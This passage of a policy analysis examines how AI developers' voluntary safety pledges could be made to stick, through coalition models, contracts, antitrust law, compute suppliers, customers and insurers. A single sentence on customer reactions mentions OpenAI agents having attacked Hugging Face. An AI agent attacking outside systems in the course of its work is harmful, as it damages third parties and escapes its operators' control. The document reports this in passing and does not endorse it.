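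The five also have to prefer waiting. Harstad's lecture notes on the model, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, give the conditions for both. If δ is only 0.5, a coalition of six is possible when k lies between about 0.39 and 0.83. If investment is cheaper than that, it matters so much that the five would rather sign a long agreement without the sixth firm. If investment is more expensive, the sixth firm loses too little by staying away.

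An AI contract might work similarly if it limited the release of models but left safety research to each company. But the five wait only because they expect the absent firm to return, so they have no reason to wait for a company that has credibly decided never to join. The members also have to choose the contract's length after they see who has joined, since a fixed length limits the coalition to three members again. Coalitions of two or three remain possible even when a coalition of six would be stable.

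The result may also apply less widely than it first appeared to. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) added a second clean technology that countries can put into use sooner. If this technology is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and large coalitions again become impossible. AI companies that could quickly adopt adequate safety tools would likewise be unable to form a large coalition.

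### Lock-in, exit fees and payments

Contracts are more useful when a company's willingness to cooperate changes over time. After a serious accident, refusing to sign a safety pledge might hurt a company more than signing. A year later, the public may have lost interest and the company may want to leave, but a five-year contract would require it to stay.

An exit fee does the same job but still lets a company leave. American courts usually refuse to enforce a fee meant as a punishment, but they accept one that reasonably estimates the loss from a breach. In the full-depth pledge of six, a company that leaves gains 7.5 and the other five lose a total of 22.5, so a fee above 7.5 might be defensible. Real companies would have trouble estimating the loss, since much of the harm is a higher risk of accidents, which falls on people outside the contract. A company unsure about the future may also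 refuse to sign a contract it can't leave cheaply.

Firms can also use contracts to pay one another to join, because a contract makes their commitments binding, which countries find hard to do. Suppose three of the six firms bind themselves by contract, then pay each of the other three 7.5 to join at full depth. The founders each get 5, instead of the 2 they would have had alone, and the other firms each get 20.

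The contract keeps firms from leaving, but no firm wants to be a founder because each would rather join last. If one of the three declined to be a founder, the other two would gain most by paying two firms to join them, and the firm that declined would get at least 6.

Members can deal with cheating by agreeing to admit inspectors, hand over records and settle disputes through binding arbitration, which keeps trade secrets out of open court. But someone has to bring a case. If AI companies are the only parties, each may overlook a rival's breach in the hope that the rival will overlook its own.

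### The Bangladesh Accord

Clothing companies have tried a pledge of this kind. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, including H&M, Inditex and Primark, and the Accord covered more than 1,600 factories.

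The agreement ran for five years. Brands paid for independent inspections in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They had to make their suppliers repair hazards, help make the repairs affordable, and stop buying from factories that refused. A committee of brands and unions heard complaints first. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award.

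In 2016, the unions used this power to bring two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that two brands had not made suppliers repair their factories quickly enough. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that the cases could proceed, and both brands settled within months. One of them agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed confidential, so the cases did little to damage their reputations with customers.

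The unions were essential because they represented the people a breach would endanger and had no competing business to protect. An AI contract would need a similar party, perhaps an insurer or a public-interest group with the right to bring a case. It would also need faster decisions, because a dispute that takes more than a year to settle could outlast the model it concerns. Some arbitration bodies do offer emergency rulings within weeks.

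Many American companies stayed out of the Accord. Its legal enforceability made it credible but also gave companies a reason to refuse it. Gap, for example, said it would sign if the agreement limited its legal liability. In July 2013 Gap joined Walmart, Target and other mostly North American companies in a rival group, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories and supported repairs, so its members were not simply free riding, but it gave unions no comparable power to take a brand to arbitration.

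Still, over 200 signatories is far more than three. The cost was small for a large retailer, and the collapse had made refusing to sign embarrassing. The brands also had power over the factories that had to do most of the work, because a factory that refused repairs could lose many of its customers at once. AI developers, by contrast, would be agreeing to restrain themselves.

### Do existing AI pledges create liability?

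The joint AI pledges so far are not enforceable contracts, so one signatory cannot sue another for breaking them. The public would also find it hard to sue. In 2009 a US appeals court ruled that workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers could not enforce the labour standards in Walmart's supply contracts, because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised the workers that it would inspect them.

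A company that publicly claims to follow a pledge may nonetheless be liable for deception if it doesn't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for protecting Europeans' personal data.

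For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine. Breaking that order can be very expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over a 2012 privacy order. Companies can also be sued under state law. The activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court let the case proceed, and Nike settled for $1.5 million in 2003.

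Deception claims work best against precise statements, such as a false report that an outside evaluator tested a model. A promise to take safety seriously is much harder to disprove. A company can also announce a change of policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its commitment to pause. Deception law therefore discourages companies from secretly breaking a pledge but lets them abandon it openly. It also places no burden on a company that never made the pledge, which gives companies a reason to stay out or to keep the wording vague.

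### What American antitrust law allows

A contract to delay new models might be illegal, in which case the companies could not rely on a court to enforce it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Under the "per se" rule, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or to limit output in order to raise prices, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Companies that lose a private case pay three times the damages, and executives can go to prison for the clearest offences.

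Safety is a weak legal defence for an agreement to limit competition itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers agreed not to compete on price when seeking work. They argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement among AI companies to release models more slowly, on the ground that racing is dangerous, would face much the same objection.

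Under antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to slow research can be as suspect as one to slow sales. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI safety agreement would have the opposite purpose, since the carmakers allegedly kept a safeguard off the market. But a plaintiff could still describe both as agreements between rivals to improve their products more slowly.

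Agreements on safety standards are legally much safer, because courts usually apply the rule of reason and recognize that common standards can help buyers. But the process for setting the standards has to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code, and the Supreme Court rejected their claim to antitrust immunity. A shared test for dangerous capabilities, with independent experts and open membership, would carry far less risk than a shared release date.

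Penalizing outsiders is riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company complained that gas utilities would not supply gas for its burner because it lacked their association's seal of approval, and that the tests for the seal were not objective. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held that even unlawful copying would not justify the boycott. Courts have since treated some boycotts more leniently, particularly when the group lacks market power, but the leading AI companies and their suppliers could hardly rely on that.

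These rules let AI companies set standards together and take precautions individually, but these measures deter outsiders least. The law is strictest about joint delays and joint penalties, which would raise the total most in the six-firm example.

### Is European law more flexible?

European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it has a written exception. Competitors can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

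In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The companies accounted for nearly all European sales. The Commission counted environmental benefits as well as lower electricity bills. An American court would be much less willing to weigh a wider public benefit against a loss of competition.

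The exception has limits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission's 2023 guidelines give some protection to joint sustainability standards, but only if companies remain free to stay out and to adopt higher standards. The guidelines do not clearly cover AI safety. Even if they did, a standard that forced outsiders to comply would lose this protection and would have to qualify for the general exception.

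### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Dario Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem when he called on the industry to "pace the frontier" on 12 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not think companies needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting.

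They may both be right, because they were talking about somewhat different things. A company can admit outside evaluators without anyone's permission, but discussing with rivals when each will train its next model is far more dangerous. A waiver limited to conversations would not necessarily cover a contract to delay, which is what would need enforcing under the theory.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the complaint calls SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying customers across the country. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day of his essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google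 made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior staff at several laboratories. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). This follows established law, which generally protects companies that jointly petition the government. The companies had not responded when these reports appeared.

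The case looks hard to win on this evidence. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Agreeing in public that the industry should slow down is not obviously a promise to do so. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which looks hard because at least one of the four companies, Anthropic, was reportedly developing its systems faster than the year before. But even a weak case can make lawyers cautious, and private emails could reveal more than the public posts do.

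All four defendants signed the White House Accord eleven days after the suit. The accord doesn't set a common pace, which may reflect legal caution or just Zuckerberg's dislike of coordination. The companies don't gain immunity because the White House acted as host. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval was no defence.

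A reliable waiver would therefore probably need a basis in legislation. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, but their customers could still sue. Congress provided stronger protection in the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make certain voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the act could cover a slowdown in AI, since its usual purpose is to increase production.

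### Would joint safety rules protect the leading companies?

Critics of such exemptions worry that leading companies would use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Suppose required audits cost $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on audits, while a newcomer with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The leaders might even prefer audits that cost more than necessary.

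Supporters can reply that the rules could cover only the most capable models, and that the required testing could increase with a model's capabilities. Small new companies would then face little burden until they built models as dangerous as those. A pause that applied only to frontier models would even help these companies catch up.

This answers the objection for a small company building ordinary products, but less well for a challenger about to reach the frontier. That company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor, while the leaders would already have spread theirs over years of sales. Exempting it would defeat the purpose if its model was as dangerous as the leaders'. A shared testing service that charged by revenue would reduce the burden without lowering the standard. Giving challengers and independent experts a vote on the tests would also help, since the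 steel conduit makers succeeded only because they could pack the meeting.

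## Could chip makers and cloud providers penalize companies that stay out?

Chip makers and cloud providers could penalize AI developers that never signed a pledge by refusing to supply them with computing power. This would hurt, because no frontier developer can manufacture its own advanced chips. But most developers own data centres or have several suppliers, so they might withstand one supplier's refusal. Many suppliers also have a conflict of interest, because they earn a lot from these developers, invest in them or compete with them. A provider that sets terms for its customers on its own would run less legal risk than competing providers that agree on a boycott.

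### What an outsider cannot make for itself

The Montreal Protocol's members could cut off an outsider's supply of CFCs. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is computing power, or "compute". A developer can write its own software and train its own researchers, but it needs tens of thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and many more to run it for customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute is also easier to control than a developer's other inputs. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can count them and keep people from using them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.

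The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make chips that Nvidia and others design. Cloud companies then put the chips in data centres and rent them out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, stresses how few companies control the early stages of this supply chain.

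| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML | All |
| Manufacturing AI processors | TSMC | Nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most |
| Chip design | Nvidia; Google | About 65%; about 20% |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 71% together |
| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon; Microsoft; Google | 26%; 19%; 16% |

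The estimates of chip designers' shares are rough. The research group Epoch AI measures compute in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million of these by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI also found that the five largest owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

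The cloud shares come from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and cover all cloud revenue, only about a third of which comes from AI. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle and China's Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3% and the specialist provider CoreWeave at 2%.

ASML dominates its stage of the chip supply chain more completely than the other companies dominate theirs, but it could hardly punish a single developer, because it sells machines to TSMC, whose chips go to careful and careless developers alike. A cloud provider controls less of its market, but it knows its customers and can cut off just one of them. It can also switch off a chip it rents out, while Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. Nvidia could require cloud companies not to rent its chips to developers that fall below some standard.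 It signed the White House Accord, but the Accord contains no provision for this.

### How a supplier could attach a safety condition

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers help governments oversee AI, much as banks help them detect money laundering. They added that providers could write safety requirements into their own terms of service without waiting for a law. A penalty might work like this:

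1. The provider adds a contract term for any customer that rents enough compute to train a frontier model. The customer has to meet a named standard, which might include hiring an independent auditor.
2. The provider checks who the customer is and who owns it, and adds up the capacity in all its accounts.
3. Before a large training run, the customer describes what it plans to do and hands over its auditor's report. The provider compares the description with its own records of how the customer uses the chips.
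4. If something doesn't match, the provider asks for an explanation and can demand a further audit.
5. If the customer still falls short, the provider refuses it new capacity, then stops the training run, and finally closes the account.

To show the scale involved in the first step, Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report runs larger than that.

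The last step, closing a developer's account, is the hardest to carry out because it would also cut off businesses and individuals who use the developer's existing models and have done nothing wrong. A provider would therefore do better to withhold training capacity first.

*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses extending customer checks to inference (running a finished model). This would catch a company that trained its model elsewhere and then rented chips to serve customers. But the paper also reports the objection that anyone can download open-weight models and run them on chips from many sources, so a handful of cloud providers cannot control their use.

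### Musk's right to reclaim

The closest public example of such a condition comes from Anthropic's May 2026 agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that the company would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

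Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Willison (2026) assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

SpaceX may not need a safety clause to withdraw from its lease with Anthropic. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, citing Anthropic's filing with US financial regulators. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that a short lease lets SpaceX take the capacity back if it needs more for its own model, Grok.

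This weakens the condition as an inducement, because a threat to cut off supply encourages good behaviour only if behaving well protects the supply, and Anthropic could meet every safety standard and still lose the data centre. The notice period is also about as long as the 90-day training run in Heim and colleagues' example, so a developer could receive notice on the first day of a dangerous run and still finish it. A more useful contract would let an independent body decide whether the customer had broken the standard, allow the supplier to suspend service immediately if so, and rule out early cancellation otherwise.

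### Which developers could a supplier hurt?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The table also includes Chinese companies, which together owned about a million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, in millions | Where it gets its compute | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
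| OpenAI | 1.7 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Each provider, in part; Nvidia, through them |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | Google's data centres, with many chips of Google's own design | TSMC, which would hurt many others too |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | Rents from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 from SpaceX and CoreWeave | Each provider, in part |
| Meta | 1.0 | Mostly Meta's data centres, with mainly Nvidia chips | Nvidia, for new chips |
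| xAI | 0.6 | Mostly its own data centres, with Nvidia chips | Nvidia, for new chips |
| Chinese developers | About 1 for all Chinese companies | Huawei and Nvidia chips; rented capacity abroad | The US government, for American chips |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most exposed because they own very little of the hardware they use. But each has several suppliers, so one provider's refusal might not be enough to keep it in the agreement. Suppose losing all its compute would lower a firm's payoff by 20, and four suppliers each provide a quarter of that compute. If one supplier refuses, the firm loses 5. In the six-firm example, a loss of 5 would keep all six firms in an agreement with a restraint of 4, where leaving gains a firm 4, but not in one with a restraint of 5, where leaving gains it 7.5. If the other suppliers replaced half the missing capacity, the loss would fall to 2.5, which isn't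 enough for a restraint of 4 either.

Whether the others could replace it depends on how scarce chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was not necessarily for rent, since companies such as Meta also use AI chips to choose which advertisements to show.

Losing a supplier would also more likely cost a developer money than prevent a dangerous training run. The 60,000 chips in Heim and colleagues' example are about 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A developer that lost half its compute could still train a very capable model if it was willing to serve fewer customers.

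Anthropic is also making itself harder to cut off. IBTimes UK reports that the company has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated data centres, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Google could refuse to sell it more, but would have less power over the chips Anthropic had already bought.

### Why a supplier might not want to

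Suppliers depend on their big customers too. SpaceX earned 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have been using more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon designed these chips itself and might struggle to find another customer for so many.

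Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. The biggest owners of its chips include Google and Amazon, which already design their own chips. If Nvidia dictated which developers they could serve, they would have another reason to use those instead.

Providers are more willing to refuse a customer during a shortage because they lose much less money when they can rent the same chips to someone else. They also have more leverage, since the refused developer has more trouble finding a replacement. The shortage may not last. Anthropic alone has disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and such spending will pay for a lot of new capacity.

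Suppliers that own shares in AI developers have another reason to be lenient. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so by penalizing these developers they would lose a customer and some of the value of their shares. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

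A supplier that builds a competing model may have the opposite bias. Google and SpaceX would both gain if Anthropic fell behind, so Anthropic could reasonably suspect their motives if they found its safety measures inadequate. Leaving the judgement to an outside auditor would help with both biases, as long as the supplier didn't choose the auditor.

Developers can also retaliate. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a developer could withdraw its models from a provider that cut it off. Epoch AI estimates that sales of Anthropic's models through cloud companies came to roughly $1 billion in 2025, of which the cloud companies reportedly kept $360 million. This is small compared with the cost of renting the chips, but a provider without Anthropic's models might also lose business customers to a rival that had them. A developer could also sue for breach of contract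 or, if several suppliers acted together, under the law on group boycotts.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider can probably use billing records, network traffic and power consumption to recognize a large training run and estimate its compute use. To confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data, which customers do not want to give. "Confidential computing", in which a chip proves a chosen fact about a task while keeping everything else secret, might eventually solve this. But Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers often compromise on security when they rush to release new chips, so commercial designs may not be secure enough for such high-stakes checks.

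A cloud provider would therefore be better at enforcing a joint delay than good testing. It would notice if a customer started training early, but not if the customer's tests were superficial. But antitrust law is also strictest on joint delays. For a pledge like the Accord, the provider could ask for proof that the developer has an auditor and a board committee. It wouldn't need access to the developer's code, but it would learn little about how well the auditor and committee do their jobs.

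A developer might also split a training run among several providers so that none sees enough to raise suspicion. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track both how fast a customer uses compute and how much it uses in total, and find ways to share information without revealing customers' secrets.

A government could solve some of these problems by imposing the condition on every supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme for frontier developers. No supplier would then lose a customer to a less demanding competitor in the same country. But the scheme would go well beyond a voluntary pledge, because it would allow only developers that accept oversight to train potentially dangerous models.

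### What happened when the United States withheld chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are evidence of what withholding chips can achieve, but they don't show whether withholding them persuades companies to change their behavior, because a Chinese developer cannot regain access by meeting a safety standard.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI. Together they had less than Anthropic was using. The export controls are probably not the only reason, since American companies have also been spending heavily on data centres.

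Yet the gap in model capabilities was much smaller. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Chinese developers have learned to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek, for example, trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first export rules. A developer that lost some of its suppliers might adapt in the same way.

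Smugglers also got some chips into China. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with considerable uncertainty, of over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024. That is too few to change the balance between the two countries, but if most of them were H100s and ended up in one place, they could be enough for a training run of the size in Heim and colleagues' example. Epoch AI's figures also leave out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

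The controls also encouraged substitutes. After the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, official Nvidia exports paused and Huawei became China's leading source of AI compute. This ranking uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200. A company facing a cut-off might therefore hope that its supplier, or the supplier's government, would eventually relent.

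A single American developer would find it harder to hold out than China did, because no government would build a chip industry for it. But it could probably rent chips from another American provider, which is much easier than smuggling them across a border.

### Could a chip coalition work without everyone?

MIRI argues that an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI could work even if some countries refused to join, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, countries outside the agreement would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Members would stop exporting chips and chipmaking equipment, and the chips that outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also monitor their own data centres so that outsiders could not secretly rent compute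 there.

MIRI would combine this with rewards, such as access to the members' computing clusters for approved uses, and with other penalties, such as import bans on outsiders' AI services. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

Heim and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the United States and its allies export advanced chips only to countries that oversee their own cloud providers. They caution that this could damage the American chip industry and works only while the United States and its partners stay ahead in chips.

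The main weakness of MIRI's plan is that China has to be inside the coalition. MIRI says the United States and China would be key players, so the plan can work without universal membership only after those two countries, which have the strongest reasons to race, have agreed to stop. Withholding chips would do little to bring China in, because it is building its own supply. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement at MIRI, acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

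Smaller outsiders could also become dangerous with fewer chips than the plan's supporters would like. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the size in Heim and colleagues' example. About 600 H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days, so 100,000 smuggled chips would be enough for dozens of clusters that could each do it. Such a run would not produce superintelligence with today's methods, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins. But MIRI concedes that better algorithms and hardware would let an outsider use fewer chips, and that the agreement therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

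Supporters can reply that a country convinced of the danger would not want to race even if it could, because superintelligence would threaten its own people too. If so, the penalties matter mainly for governments that think the danger is exaggerated. Those governments would also be the least likely to accept that other countries have a right to attack their data centres.

A company pledge has more modest aims, and American suppliers might be able to enforce it against American companies that stay out. They would have less power over Chinese developers, because the United States already withholds its best chips from them, however careful they are. The United States could offer them better chips in return for meeting a safety standard, but only if it was willing to strengthen its main rival.

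## Could customers, insurers and investors penalize companies that stay out?

Customers, insurers and investors can make careless AI development more expensive, but they respond mainly to risks that could cost them money. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, and nobody sells enough insurance to cover one. Two older industry programmes suggest that private pressure works better when a regulator backs it. Chemical companies that joined a pledge without sanctions reduced pollution no faster than those that didn't join. Nuclear operators accepted strict inspections, and their insurers saw the results.

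### What could a customer demand?

A business could refuse to buy from any developer that falls below a named standard. Its contract might require an independent auditor's report before the first purchase and every year afterwards, and let the business cancel if the developer fails an audit. A developer that met the standard without signing the pledge could qualify by sending the same report.

Many large companies already ask for a security audit before they buy online software. Microsoft has required some suppliers of AI systems to hold a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a supplier has procedures for dealing with risk, but a developer could hold one without promising to delay a dangerous model.

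A developer can depend on a few customers for much of its revenue. Two buyers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). But as with the loss of one cloud provider, the penalty is smaller if the developer can find a replacement, and while computing power is scarce, it could sell the freed capacity to someone else.

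### Why customers mostly punish harm to themselves

Suppose a bank could switch to a more careful developer at a cost of $1 million a year. If its current developer has a 5% chance each year of leaking the bank's data, and a leak would cost the bank $40 million, switching saves it an average of $2 million a year in losses, so the bank switches.

Now suppose the danger is a 5% chance of an accident that costs 40,000 businesses $1 million each. Losing the bank as a customer might make the developer slightly more careful and lower that chance to 4.995%. This would save the businesses $2 million in total on average, twice the cost of switching, but the bank's own share would be only $50. The bank therefore stays, as does every other customer in its position. A boycott on behalf of the public has the same free-rider problem as the pledge it is meant to enforce.

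Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit this reasoning. Despite the summer's hacking incidents, its revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls the quarter weak by the company's standards and blames unpopular models, a strong new rival from OpenAI and problems with how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. Customers apparently cared about quality and their own privacy, and some preferred OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. But total revenue is a crude measure of how customers reacted to the incidents, and since OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents too, worried customers had few obviously safer alternatives.

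### How an insurer could reward precautions

An insurer can make a developer pay every year for the risk of a loss that may be far off. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The average loss is $1 million a year, and an insurer might charge $1.5 million to cover its costs and make a profit. If independent testing halves the risk, the premium might fall to $750,000, so the developer would save money if testing cost less than $750,000 a year. The insurer could also make testing a condition of cover, or refuse to insure a developer that has no auditor.

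Insurers already often run what amounts to an audit before they write an AI policy, simulating how likely the model is to make errors, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Specialists such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, and Britain's Testudo hope to sell more AI insurance.

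The amounts insured are small, though. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Anthropic took in that much about every seven hours in the third quarter. A developer of that size could do without the policy, so refusing to sell it one would hardly be a penalty.

David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could help enforce the White House Accord. If a company's internal team reported a safety problem under the Accord, an insurer might in some circumstances deny cover to the company's directors and officers, who would then have to pay for their own defense. This would give them a strong reason to fix the problem, but it would also give the team a reason not to record it. A company that never signed might have no such report for an insurer to use, so the penalty could fall on members, as it did in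 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. An insurer could avoid this by asking all developers for the same reports, including those that hadn't signed.

### Excluding AI altogether

Much of the recent activity in insurance concerns businesses that use AI. Their ordinary policies often neither mention AI nor rule it out, and the broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. Insurers have begun to write exclusions, which remove a type of loss from a policy. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader one (Insurance Journal, 2026).

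| Exclusion | Losses it removes |
|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI, under general liability policies |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | Only harms such as defamation, under the same policies |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Claims over almost any use or development of AI, under policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties |

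By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to the newsletter aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Insurers that exclude too much may also lose business, since Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

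These exclusions do little for a safety pledge because they apply to all generative AI, whether the developer is careful or careless. An exclusion that spared models from audited developers would work much better, since every insured customer would have a private reason to ask for the audit. Insurers could start from AI policies that cover only a model named in advance and used for a stated purpose, and decline to name models whose developers fall below the standard.

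### Why nobody can insure a catastrophe

Insurers can cover large numbers of losses when the losses are mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is less than one in 500. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would cause all their losses at once, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million but has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. It therefore has to keep far more money in reserve and charge customers for the cost of holding it.

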